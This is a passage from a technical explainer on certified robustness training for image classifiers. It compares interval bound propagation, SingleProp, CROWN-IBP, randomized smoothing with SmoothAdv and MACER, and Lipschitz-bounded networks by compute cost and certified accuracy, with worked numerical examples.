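Both z ranges are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The margin is lowest when h₂ is at its minimum and h₁ is at its maximum, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6. IBP therefore guarantees a margin of at least 0.6.

The true minimum margin is 0.8. Both ReLUs stay active throughout the box, so the margin equals 2(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂, which is lowest at (0.5, 0.1). A single sign step of size ε finds this point, since the margin rises with both inputs and the attacker lowers both. No input produces a margin of 0.6, because that would require h₂ to be at its lowest, where x₁ is 0.5, and h₁ to be at its highest, where x₁ is 0.7.

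The attack gets the exact answer here only because the margin is linear inside the box. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, 200 PGD steps with ten random restarts failed to change a network's classification of a handwritten eight, but an exact solver found a perturbation within the same radius that changed it to a two.

### From bounds to a loss

To turn the bounds into a loss, Gowal and colleagues construct a set of worst-case scores ẑ, in which the right class gets its lower limit and every other class its upper limit. They feed these scores into cross-entropy, the usual classification loss ℓ, and mix the result with the loss on the clean scores z:

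$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\varepsilon), y).$$

With two classes, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for a margin m. In the worked example, the clean loss is 0.26 and the worst-case loss is 0.44, so the mixed loss with κ = ½ is 0.35. Adversarial training would instead minimise the loss at the true minimum margin of 0.8, which is 0.37.

The bound on the margin can be tighter if the last layer's weights are subtracted before bounding. Suppose the right class's score is 3h₂ and the other class's is h₁ + h₂, so the margin is still 2h₂ − h₁. Bounding the two scores separately gives 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2, because h₂ is at its lowest in one score and at its highest in the other. Subtracting the weights first gives 0.6 again. On MNIST at radius 0.4, this refinement and the choice of cross-entropy over another loss together raised the small network's certified accuracy from 69.91%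 to 75.06%, but the largest network's by only two points.

### How training tightens the bound

The gap between 0.6 and 0.8 in the example comes entirely from x₁. Raising x₁ by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the margin through h₂ and subtracts 0.1 through h₁, so the net effect is 0.1. IBP adds the sizes of the two effects and gets 0.3. For x₂ the two effects have the same sign, so x₂ adds nothing to the gap.

The gap therefore depends on the weights, which training can change. If the weight from x₁ to h₁ falls from 1 to 0.5, the guaranteed margin rises from 0.6 to 0.95 and the true minimum from 0.8 to 1.05, so the gap halves. At a weight of 0, both are 1.2. Gradient descent on the IBP loss pushes this weight down more strongly than adversarial training would, because a small reduction raises the guaranteed margin by 0.7 times its size and the true minimum by only 0.5 times.

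But the weight may have helped the network tell the classes apart. Gowal and colleagues found that most of the weights in the first-layer filters of their IBP-trained networks were close to zero. They concluded that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can learn, so they recommend larger networks.

Comparing interval bounds with an exact solver on the same IBP-trained networks shows how tight the bounds had become. The solver had ten minutes per image. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the interval bounds certified 91.79% of the images and the solver certified 91.95%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 31.56% and 32.04%. The bounds were looser on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where they certified 44.12% and the solver certified 50.02%. Training probably penalizes the cancelling weights less at a smaller radius, because the gap they cause shrinks in proportion to ε.

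Interval bounds are nearly useless on networks trained without IBP. *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2021) applied them to a small PGD-trained MNIST network that classified 99.14% of clean images correctly. At radius 0.1, the bounds certified none of the images, compared with 94.35% for an IBP-trained network of the same design.

A newly initialised network has the same problem. With a common random initialisation, a layer with 512 inputs and its ReLUs make the box about 13 times as wide, while the clean values stay about the same size. After three such layers, the box is about 2,000 times its original width, and the worst-case scores contain almost no information about the image. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, and gradually lower κ to ½ or 0 while raising ε to its target.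 On MNIST at radius 0.4, no network trained without the gradual increase in ε got above 11.35% accuracy. That is exactly the share of ones in the test set, so these networks had probably learned to predict "one" every time. The gradual increase can take up much of a run, and on CIFAR-10 it lasted half of the training steps.

### Counting the passes

Published counts for IBP range from two passes to three times the cost of standard training. They are compatible, because they count different things.

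Computing bounds for an affine layer takes two products, Wμ and |W|r, where an ordinary forward pass takes one, so computing the bounds for the whole network is about as much work as two forward passes. The backward pass also doubles because it has to differentiate through both products, so an update on the worst-case loss alone takes 2T. The clean loss in the mixed objective adds another forward and backward pass, which brings the total to 3T.

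The centre of the box can't replace the clean pass, because the centre and the clean value differ once the box goes through a ReLU whose input range includes both negative and positive values. For example, a unit with a clean value of 1 and a range of −1 to 3 has its centre at 1. After the ReLU, the range is 0 to 3 and the centre is 1.5, while the clean value is still 1.

The count also depends on how the programmer writes the affine layer. Boopathy and colleagues present IBP in terms of the two ends of the range:

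$$u' = W_+u + W_-l + b, \qquad l' = W_+l + W_-u + b,$$

where W₊ keeps only the positive weights and W₋ only the negative ones. The result is identical, but it takes four products per layer instead of two.

| Method | Forward products per layer | Compute per update |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 | T |
| IBP, worst-case loss only | 2 | 2T |
| IBP with clean loss | 3 | 3T |
| IBP from the two ends, worst-case loss only | 4 | 4T |
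| IBP from the two ends, with clean loss | 5 | 5T |

Gowal and colleagues timed an epoch of MNIST training for their small network on one graphics processor. They compared IBP with standard training, seven-step PGD and a certified method by Eric Wong and colleagues that uses more precise bounds.

| Training method | Seconds per epoch | Slowdown measured | Slowdown by pass count |
|---|---|---|---|
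| Standard | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| IBP | 3.5 | 2.3 | 3 |
| PGD, seven steps | 8.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 to 8 |
| Wong and colleagues | about 120 | about 80 | – |

IBP was faster than expected from its count of 3T, probably because of fixed work per batch, such as loading the images. PGD's running time matched the lower of its two counts.

By these timings, IBP is 2.4 times as fast as seven-step PGD. The seven attack steps add seven seconds to the 1.5 seconds for standard training, or one second each, so two-step PGD would take 3.5 seconds, the same as IBP. Switching from ten-step PGD to IBP would therefore save a lot of time per update. One-step attacks and free training should both be faster than IBP, but they don't provide its guarantee.

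### Accuracy in 2018

Gowal and colleagues' 2018 accuracies are now mainly of historical interest. For interval-bound training on CIFAR-10, the later benchmark figures that Melis and colleagues reproduce are about six percentage points higher at radius 2/255 and three points higher at 8/255. But the 2018 results compare the methods under the same set-up, with an attack of 200 PGD steps and ten restarts.

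| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.30 | 96.27 | – |
| | Wong and colleagues | 86.48 | 73.84 | 73.08 |
| | IBP | 98.34 | 93.88 | 91.95 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | PGD | 93.82 | 70.94 | – |
| | Wong and colleagues | 81.90 | 67.59 | 62.04 |
| | IBP | 85.18 | 67.54 | 62.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 84.46 | 57.99 | – |
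| | Wong and colleagues | 63.99 | 54.89 | 50.04 |
| | IBP | 70.16 | 54.91 | 50.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 79.67 | 24.05 | – |
| | Wong and colleagues | 28.97 | 21.86 | 20.79 |
| | IBP | 49.49 | 34.77 | 32.04 |

In the last three rows, IBP has higher accuracy under attack than adversarial training, 34.77% compared with 24.05%, but Gowal and colleagues warn in a footnote that this holds only for the network sizes they tried. The best PGD-trained network they knew of, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47.04% accuracy under a 20-step attack without restarts, while Gowal and colleagues' own large network kept 39.9% under the same attack. Their PGD baseline was therefore weak, and the step size of 0.1 in its training attack may be one reason. A radius of 8/255 is only 0.031, so if both figures use the same scale, a single step could overshoot the permitted range. On the other three tasks, PGD training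 gave higher accuracy under attack by two to three and a half points, and it gave higher clean accuracy on all four.

IBP improved with network size. The small network has 471,000 weights in its CIFAR-10 version, the medium one 1.2 million and the large one 17 million.

| Network | MNIST, 0.4: certified (%) | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean / certified (%) | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
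| Small | 75.06 | 60.46 / 43.57 | 38.37 / 27.07 |
| Medium | 81.98 | 62.72 / 45.22 | 41.77 / 27.67 |
| Large | 83.67 | 70.16 / 50.02 | 49.49 / 32.04 |

The MNIST column gives the median of ten runs, certified with interval bounds alone, so it slightly understates what an exact solver could prove.

Size also explains the tie with Wong and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. That method was too demanding to run on the large network, so its 50.04% comes from a network no larger than the medium one. The medium IBP network reached 45.22%. Wong and colleagues' more precise bounds gave better results at a given network size, but IBP caught up because it was fast enough to train the large network, which has 14 times as many weights as the medium one.

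The largest test used ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with all 1,000 classes and a radius of only 1/255. The PGD-trained network misclassified 51.52% of clean images and 70.03% under attack, while the IBP network misclassified 84.04% of clean images and 90.88% under attack. Interval bounds proved the IBP network correct and robust on 6.13% of the images (a certified error of 93.87%), compared with the 0.1% that random guessing would get right. Nobody else had such a guarantee on ImageNet in 2018, but the IBP network had only a third of the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy.

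### SingleProp: one extra pass

IBP with a clean loss carries the clean values and the interval centres and radii through the network. SingleProp, a method from Boopathy and colleagues, drops the centres and uses the clean values in their place. It carries the clean value z and one half-width v for each unit, and treats the unit's range as z − v to z + v.

An affine layer multiplies v by |W|, just as IBP does with the radius. If z − v and z + v have the same sign, the ReLU is definitely on or definitely off, and v either stays the same or becomes zero. If their signs differ, one version of the method, SingleProp-Zero, replaces v with (z + v)/2, which is the half-width IBP would get from the same range. The other version, SingleProp-FastLin, imitates a more precise certifier and uses

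$$\tfrac34 v + \tfrac12 z - \frac{z^2}{4v}.$$

An update needs one more forward and one more backward pass than standard training, so it takes 2T.

With this shortcut, the bounds computed during training are no longer guaranteed to hold. The earlier unit, with a clean value of 1 and a range of −1 to 3, has a true range of 0 to 3 after the ReLU. SingleProp-Zero computes a half-width of 1.5 and leaves the centre at 1, which gives a range of −0.5 to 2.5 and misses the highest values the unit can take. The training loss may therefore be lower than the true worst case. Boopathy and colleagues argue that no certified training method guarantees anything about images outside the training set, so a certifier has to check each new image anyway. They use IBP to produce valid certificates for the trained networks. They also report that the clean values in trained networks lie very close to the true midpoints.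 This is expected if few ReLUs are undecided, because only undecided ReLUs shift the midpoint.

The table gives their times and certified accuracies at radius 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The network sizes don't exactly match those of Gowal and colleagues.

| Network | IBP, seconds per epoch | SingleProp, seconds per epoch | Speed-up | IBP certified (%) | SingleProp certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
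| MNIST, small | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 84.82 | 82.93 |
| MNIST, medium | 15.0 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 88.63 | 86.05 |
| MNIST, wide | 87.7 | 53.1 | 1.7 | 89.35 | 87.59 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 14.8 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 25.99 | 24.51 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 43.7 | 21.6 | 2.0 | 25.68 | 21.94 |

Going from 3T to 2T should make training 1.5 times as fast, but every measured speed-up is higher. This could be because the IBP code computed both ends of the range, as in the paper's equations. IBP would then take 5T, and the expected speed-up would be 2.5. The measured values all lie between 1.5 and 2.5. If this explanation is right, SingleProp would have a smaller advantage over IBP written with centres and radii. The medium MNIST result is also uncertain, since a second table in the same paper gives 8.9 and 5.8 seconds for networks with identical accuracies, a speed-up of only 1.5.

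SingleProp certifies 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points fewer images than IBP, and its results vary more from run to run. Over five runs on the small MNIST network, the average gap was 3.4 points instead of the 1.9 in the table. At 2T, SingleProp takes about as much compute as training with a one-step attack.

### Attack-free methods that are slower than attacks

IBP and SingleProp are fast because they keep only one or two extra numbers per unit. More precise certified methods also train without an attack, and some are far slower than PGD.

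Convex relaxation, the approach of Wong and colleagues, tracks how each unit depends on the input. An undecided ReLU isn't linear, so the method encloses it between straight lines. For a ReLU whose input x lies between −1 and 3, the upper line is ¾(x + 1), which meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. The method can then multiply the layers out into a linear lower bound on the margin, and effects that cancel in the network also cancel in this bound. In the worked example no ReLU is undecided, so the bound is x₁ + 3x₂. Its minimum over the box is exactly 0.8, compared with the 0.6 that IBP could guarantee.

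To draw these lines, the method needs the range of every hidden unit that feeds a ReLU. In the most precise version, each range requires its own pass back through the earlier layers. The CIFAR-10 version of the small network has about 8,300 hidden units, so a single image could require thousands of passes. Wong and colleagues reduce the number of passes by estimating the ranges from random projections. Even with 50 projections, the method took about 120 seconds per epoch in Gowal and colleagues' test, which is 34 times as long as IBP and 14 times as long as seven-step PGD. Boopathy and colleagues report that training methods based on convex relaxation require more than 100 times as much computation as standard training.

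CROWN-IBP, a compromise between the two, takes the ranges of the hidden units from IBP and uses linear bounds only for the final margins. With ten classes there are nine margins, and each needs its own backward sweep. The nine sweeps add roughly 9T to IBP's 3T, for a total of about 12T per update, which is more than ten-step PGD by either way of counting. Boopathy and colleagues estimate that CROWN-IBP takes 27 times as long as standard training, multiplying a cited ninefold slowdown relative to IBP by IBP's 3T. Training commonly shifts from the linear bounds to pure IBP as ε rises, in which case the slowdown applies to only part of the run.

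The extra compute does raise certified accuracy. On the small CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, Boopathy and colleagues list certified accuracies of 24.51% for SingleProp, 25.99% for IBP and 29.24% for CROWN-IBP. By their count, CROWN-IBP uses nine times as much compute per update as IBP to gain 3.25 points.

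## Training on random noise instead of attacks

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it. It works with any network, whereas interval bounds prove little unless training has tightened them. Training a network for smoothing needs no attack, because the network only has to classify noisy images correctly. Training time depends on how many noisy copies of each image go into an update. Plain noise training uses one copy and takes about as long as standard training, while MACER's main setting uses 16 copies and takes about 16 times as long.

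### The certificate

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every pixel value. Suppose the network gives the most common answer on a share p_A of noisy copies and the runner-up on a share p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the vote stays the same for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

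$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. For σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.33, so R = 0.125 × 4.65 ≈ 0.58.

Salman, Yang and colleagues give a short proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). Averaging over the noise smooths out sudden jumps in the network's answers, so Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B) can each change by at most 1/σ per unit of movement in the input. In the example, 1/σ is 4, so a perturbation of length 1 can lower the first value by at most 4 and raise the second by at most 4, shrinking the gap between them by at most 8. The gap of 4.65 therefore can't close before the perturbation reaches a length of 4.65/8 ≈ 0.58.

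The formula holds for any network. No larger radius can be proved from p_A and p_B alone, because a linear classifier with the same two probabilities would change its answer just beyond R.

The radius depends heavily on how consistent the network is. At σ = 0.25, with p_B = 1 − p_A, the radius is 0.06 for p_A = 0.6, 0.32 for p_A = 0.9 and 0.77 for p_A = 0.999. Raising σ increases the radius for given probabilities but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the vote was right on 67% of unaltered images at σ = 0.25 and on 44% at σ = 1.

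Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. They use a lower limit for p_A that keeps the chance of a false certificate to at most 0.1%. The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the lower limit is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25 the cap is 0.95, so certified accuracy at radius 1 is zero regardless of training.

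### One noisy copy per image

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 13.9, 24 times the radius in the example. A network trained only on clean images has not learned to classify images this noisy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that such a network has much lower certified accuracy than one trained on noise.

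Cohen and colleagues therefore add fresh noise to each training image and otherwise train as usual. Each update takes one forward and one backward pass, or T. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* nevertheless lists greater training compute as a drawback of smoothing. Adding noise requires no extra passes, so the extra compute arises when someone has to retrain an already trained network before smoothing it.

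Plain noise training teaches the network to classify noisy images correctly, but it doesn't directly optimize for a large certified radius. Cohen and colleagues suspected that training for a larger radius would work better. SmoothAdv and MACER both do this, but only MACER does it without running an attack.

### Attacking the vote

SmoothAdv, the method of Salman and colleagues, is adversarial training for the smoothed classifier. It draws m noisy versions of an image and searches for one perturbation x′ − x that, added to all of them, most reduces the average probability of the right class:

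$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; -\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m F_y(x'+\eta_i)\Big),$$

where F_y is the probability the network gives the right class and η_i is the noise in copy i.

The loss has to average the probabilities across noisy copies before taking the logarithm. Suppose the network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on another, and an attacker could lower either the 0.9 to 0.5 or the 0.1 to 0.01. Lowering the 0.9 does more damage to the vote, and it raises the SmoothAdv loss from 0.69 to 1.20, while lowering the 0.1 raises it only to 0.79. An attack that averaged the two copies' separate losses would instead lower the 0.1, on a copy the network already misclassifies. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack of that kind and found it ineffective.

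Each attack step and the weight update run a forward and backward pass on m copies. With K attack steps, an update takes m(K + 1)T by the usual count, or m(2K + 3)/3 × T by the lower one. Salman and colleagues used up to eight copies and ten steps on CIFAR-10, so an update took up to 88T or 61T. They also tried estimating the attack's gradient from forward passes alone, which would have saved time and memory, but the attack was weak.

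The attack raised certified accuracy considerably. The table compares the best network at each ℓ2 radius.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Plain noise training: certified (%) | SmoothAdv: certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61 | 73 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.75 | 10 | 24 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49 | 56 |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19 | 28 |

Ordinary PGD training followed by smoothing gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv, because it hardens the network's individual answers and not the vote.

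These certificates also allow a rough comparison with interval bounds. On CIFAR-10, any ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.435, so a certificate at that ℓ2 radius covers it. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of test images this way, with 86.2% clean accuracy. Both figures are higher than those Melis and colleagues report for the hybrid network AD-CERT, which had 65.08% certified and 79.21% clean accuracy. But the smoothed network was the best in its paper, where some networks used extra training data. Without extra data, certified accuracy would probably be about 62%, judging from the figures at radii 0.25 and 0.5, and the certificates are only probabilistic.

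At 8/255 the ranking reverses, and training on interval bounds does better, reaching 35.28%. Smoothing needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to cover this case, and SmoothAdv without extra data certified 24% at 1.75. Much of the ℓ2 guarantee covers perturbations that the ℓ∞ attacker can't make.

### How MACER avoids the attack

Zhai and colleagues put the certified radius itself into MACER's loss, so that ordinary weight updates increase it.

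The vote counts can't be used for gradient-based training because their gradient is zero. If the network classifies 15 of 16 noisy copies correctly, a tiny change in the weights leaves the count at 15. MACER instead averages the network's probabilities over the copies, because these change smoothly with the weights. The radius formula still holds for a classifier that picks the class with the highest average probability. Before computing the radius, MACER multiplies the scores by 16, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1 and makes the average behave more like a vote.

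The slope of Φ⁻¹ causes another difficulty. It is about 37 at p = 0.99 and about 2,500 at p = 0.9999, so training to increase the radius without limit would produce exploding gradients. MACER therefore stops rewarding an image once its radius reaches a target ρ. The loss for one image is

$$L = -\log \hat z_y + \lambda\,\max(\rho - \hat R,\, 0)\cdot \mathbf 1[\text{correct}],$$

where ẑ_y is the average probability of the right class, R̂ is the estimated radius and λ sets the weight of the radius term. The last factor is 1 if the averaged answer is right and 0 otherwise.

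The first term is an ordinary classification loss computed on the same noisy copies, so the clean image never goes through the network. When the smoothed network misclassifies an image, this is the only term used, because enlarging the radius around a wrong answer would not help.

For example, when σ = 0.25, the CIFAR-10 settings are λ = 12 and ρ = 1, just above the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify. For an image with average probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the classification term is 0.01 and the radius term is 12 × (1 − 0.58) = 5.02. The loss on this image therefore pushes the network almost entirely towards more consistency under noise, while plain noise training would have little left to correct.

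Zhai and colleagues designed the loss as an upper bound on the certified error rate. With only 16 copies, the loss just estimates that bound, so the guarantee comes from the sampling after training, as it does for SmoothAdv.

A MACER update with m noisy copies of each input takes mT. With the same m and K attack steps, a SmoothAdv update takes K + 1 times as long by the usual count and (2K + 3)/3 times as long by the lower one. For ten attack steps, MACER should be 11 or 7.7 times as fast per update.

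### The 2020 timings

Zhai and colleagues timed the three methods on the same machine, using a 110-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. The average certified radius is the mean over all test images, counting the radius as zero when the vote is wrong. All the networks below use σ = 0.25.

| Dataset | Method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total hours | Average certified radius |
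|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain noise | 31.4 | 150 | 1.31 | 0.416 |
| | SmoothAdv | 1,990.1 | 150 | 82.92 | 0.538 |
| | MACER | 504.0 | 440 | 61.60 | 0.556 |
| ImageNet | Plain noise | 2,154.5 | 90 | 53.86 | 0.470 |
| | SmoothAdv | 7,723.8 | 90 | 193.10 | 0.528 |
| | MACER | 3,537.1 | 120 | 117.90 | 0.544 |

MACER was 3.9 times as fast as SmoothAdv per epoch on CIFAR-10, well below 7.7 or 11. The two methods used different numbers of copies. The next table shows these numbers, along with the time per epoch as a multiple of the time for plain noise training.

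| Dataset | Method | Copies m | Attack steps K | Lower count | Usual count | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 8 | 10 | 61.3 | 88 | 63.4 |
| | MACER | 16 | – | 16 | 16 | 16.1 |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv | 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 3 | 3.6 |
| | MACER | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the lower count predicts both times almost exactly. Sixteen copies took 16 times as long as one, so running them in parallel saved no time on this machine. The graphics processor was presumably already busy with a single copy of each image in the batch. If MACER had used eight copies, as SmoothAdv did, it would have been about 7.9 times as fast per epoch.

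On ImageNet, SmoothAdv was even slower than the usual count predicts. It used a different attack, DDN, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. That search may add overhead that the count leaves out.

On CIFAR-10, MACER was 3.9 times as fast as SmoothAdv per epoch but only 1.3 times as fast over a whole run, because it trained for nearly three times as many epochs. To answer the objection that longer training explained MACER's better results, Zhai and colleagues also ran it for 150 epochs. This took 21 hours, about a quarter of SmoothAdv's time, and gave an average certified radius of 0.531, compared with 0.538 for SmoothAdv. They call this comparable performance at four times the speed, which is a fair description at σ = 0.25, although at a radius of 0.75 the shorter MACER run certified 42% of images and SmoothAdv 47%.

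At σ = 0.5, MACER's fourfold speed-up probably doesn't exist. Zhai and colleagues again list 82.92 hours for SmoothAdv, but they say this network was trained with two noisy copies instead of eight. By the pass count, it should have taken a quarter as long, or about 21 hours, the same as MACER. They picked the SmoothAdv network with the largest average certified radius at each noise level, and at σ = 0.25 that network used the most copies and the most attack steps that Salman and colleagues tried. With fewer copies or steps, MACER's advantage would shrink or reverse. For example, SmoothAdv with one copy and ten steps takes 7.7T by the lower count, less than half of MACER's 16T.

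MACER can use fewer copies too. At σ = 0.25 and 440 epochs, eight copies gave an average certified radius of 0.538, the same as SmoothAdv. Based on the number of passes, that run would take about 31 hours, which would make MACER 2.7 times as fast as SmoothAdv over the whole run with the same number of copies. Two copies gave 0.519. The number of copies matters more at σ = 0.5, where the average radius was 0.712 with 16 copies, 0.589 with two and 0.306 with one. Plain noise training reached 0.491.

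### "More than an order of magnitude"

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe MACER differently in *Et Tu Certifications*. They state that it can increase the average certified radius by 10–20% but raises the training cost by "more than an order of magnitude". They don't name the method they compare it with.

The baseline is very likely plain noise training. In Zhai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 timings, MACER takes 16 times as long as plain noise training per epoch and 47 times as long over the whole run. Both claims about speed can then be true, because MACER takes less time than training with a slow attack but far more than training on noise alone.

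The rest of the statement fits ImageNet better. On ImageNet, MACER increased the average certified radius by 15–17% over plain noise training, but with two noisy copies of each image it took only 2.2 times as long in total. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, where training did take about an order of magnitude longer, the increase was 34%. Combining the training time from CIFAR-10 with the improvement from ImageNet makes MACER look worse than it was on either dataset.

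The radius term accounts for only part of that 34% gain. The rest comes from more copies and longer training. When Zhai and colleagues set λ to zero and kept the 16 copies, the average radius was 0.488, about halfway between plain noise training and full MACER. At σ = 0.5, the radius term accounted for most of the gain, since removing it reduced the average radius from 0.726 to 0.515.

### What the average radius hides

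Two networks can have the same average certified radius but suit different purposes. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

| Method | Radius 0 (%) | 0.5 (%) | 1.0 (%) | 1.5 (%) | 1.75 (%) | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 65 | 41 | 23 | 9 | 4 | 0.491 |
| SmoothAdv | 50 | 44 | 38 | 29 | 23 | 0.709 |
| MACER, 150 epochs | 62 | 50 | 38 | 21 | 13 | 0.712 |
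| MACER, 440 epochs | 66 | 53 | 38 | 19 | 12 | 0.726 |

MACER certifies more images than SmoothAdv at radii below 1, but fewer at larger radii. At a radius of 1.75, SmoothAdv certifies nearly twice as many images as MACER, so MACER's slightly higher average is irrelevant to someone who needs a guarantee at that radius.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat is right on a tenth of the test images, and noise never changes its answer. At σ = 10, each cat image would get a certified radius of 38, so the average over all test images would be 3.8, about five times the best value in the table.

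Sun and colleagues also found that existing training methods raise the average certified radius while making networks less robust on hard images. SmoothAdv's row fits this finding, since its average is much higher than that of plain noise training, but the share of images its vote gets right is 15 percentage points lower. With MACER on MNIST at σ = 1, the average similarly rose from 1.417 to 1.520 while accuracy at radius 0 fell from 95% to 89%. Sun and colleagues reached a state-of-the-art average on CIFAR-10 using strategies that included discarding the hard images. Anyone claiming that one smoothing method matches another in less time should therefore report certified accuracy at the radius that matters to the user.

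### Work since 2025

No newer direct timing comparison seems to have replaced the 2020 one between MACER and SmoothAdv. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) trains without attacks by using consistency regularization, a 2020 technique that penalizes a network when its predictions differ across noisy copies of the same image. The penalty needs at least two copies, so an update takes 2T or more.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* mainly aims to choose a suitable noise level for each image instead of one level for all. To learn this choice, it estimates the certified radius of training images at several candidate noise levels, so the sampling normally done after training becomes part of training. The paper reports that far fewer samples are enough here, with minimal loss of performance, and also tests training on only part of the data.

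Other recent work does not change the training objective. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, because certifying 50,000 ImageNet images by sampling can take over 1,500 GPU-hours. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new certified radius that, unlike the original, also accounts for how sensitive the underlying network is to changes in its input.

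## Networks with bounded sensitivity

Interval bounds and noisy copies both add computation for every training image. A network with bounded sensitivity has a limit on how fast its scores can change as the image changes. Most of the extra computation for this kind of network depends only on the weights, so it happens once per update regardless of batch size.

### The certificate

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores for an image x. The network is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if

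$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every image and every perturbation. The smallest L for which this holds is the network's Lipschitz constant.

To change the answer, an attacker has to close the margin M between the leading score and the runner-up. A change of length d in the scores does this fastest by lowering the leading score by d/√2 and raising the runner-up by d/√2, which takes √2·d off the margin. A perturbation δ changes the scores by at most L‖δ‖, so the answer stays the same as long as

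$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

At a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, the margin has to exceed √2 × 0.141 ≈ 0.20 if L = 1, and 2.0 if L = 10.

The Lipschitz bound L doesn't change after training, so certifying an input takes one forward pass. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set this way in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took more than ten hours.

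A large margin guarantees little robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of this work, tracks the margin of an ordinary network as the input moves away from a CIFAR-10 image. The margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

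### Why orthogonal layers tighten the bound

Computing L exactly is NP-hard, but multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound. The constant of an affine layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1.

In ordinary networks this product is far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and divides the second by ten, and the next layer divides the first by ten and doubles the second. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers multiply both values by 0.2, which is the true constant. The product is accurate only when the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, and the error compounds with depth.

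An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. It stretches all directions equally, so this mismatch can't arise, and a product of orthogonal matrices has a norm of exactly 1. A ReLU can shorten a vector, so many of these networks use MaxMin instead, which takes units in pairs and outputs the larger value, then the smaller. MaxMin only reorders the values, so it preserves length.

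Training can also tighten the bound without making the layers orthogonal. GloRo, a method from Leino and colleagues, penalises a large product of norms. On CIFAR-10, the product was on the order of ten million for a standard network and 15.8 for a GloRo network. A search for the steepest change in the GloRo network's scores found a slope of 11.0, so the true constant lies between 11.0 and 15.8. On Tiny-ImageNet the bound was looser, at 12.5, while the steepest slope found was 5.9. Leino and colleagues estimate that using 11.0 as the bound instead of 15.8 would raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 64%.

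A global Lipschitz constant has to bound the network's sensitivity everywhere, although the network may be less sensitive near real images. The steepest slopes found around the CIFAR-10 test images averaged only 3.7. But Leino and colleagues prove that if a network's local constants certify some set of points, another network exists whose global constant certifies the same points. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find that network.

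### A loss on the ordinary forward pass

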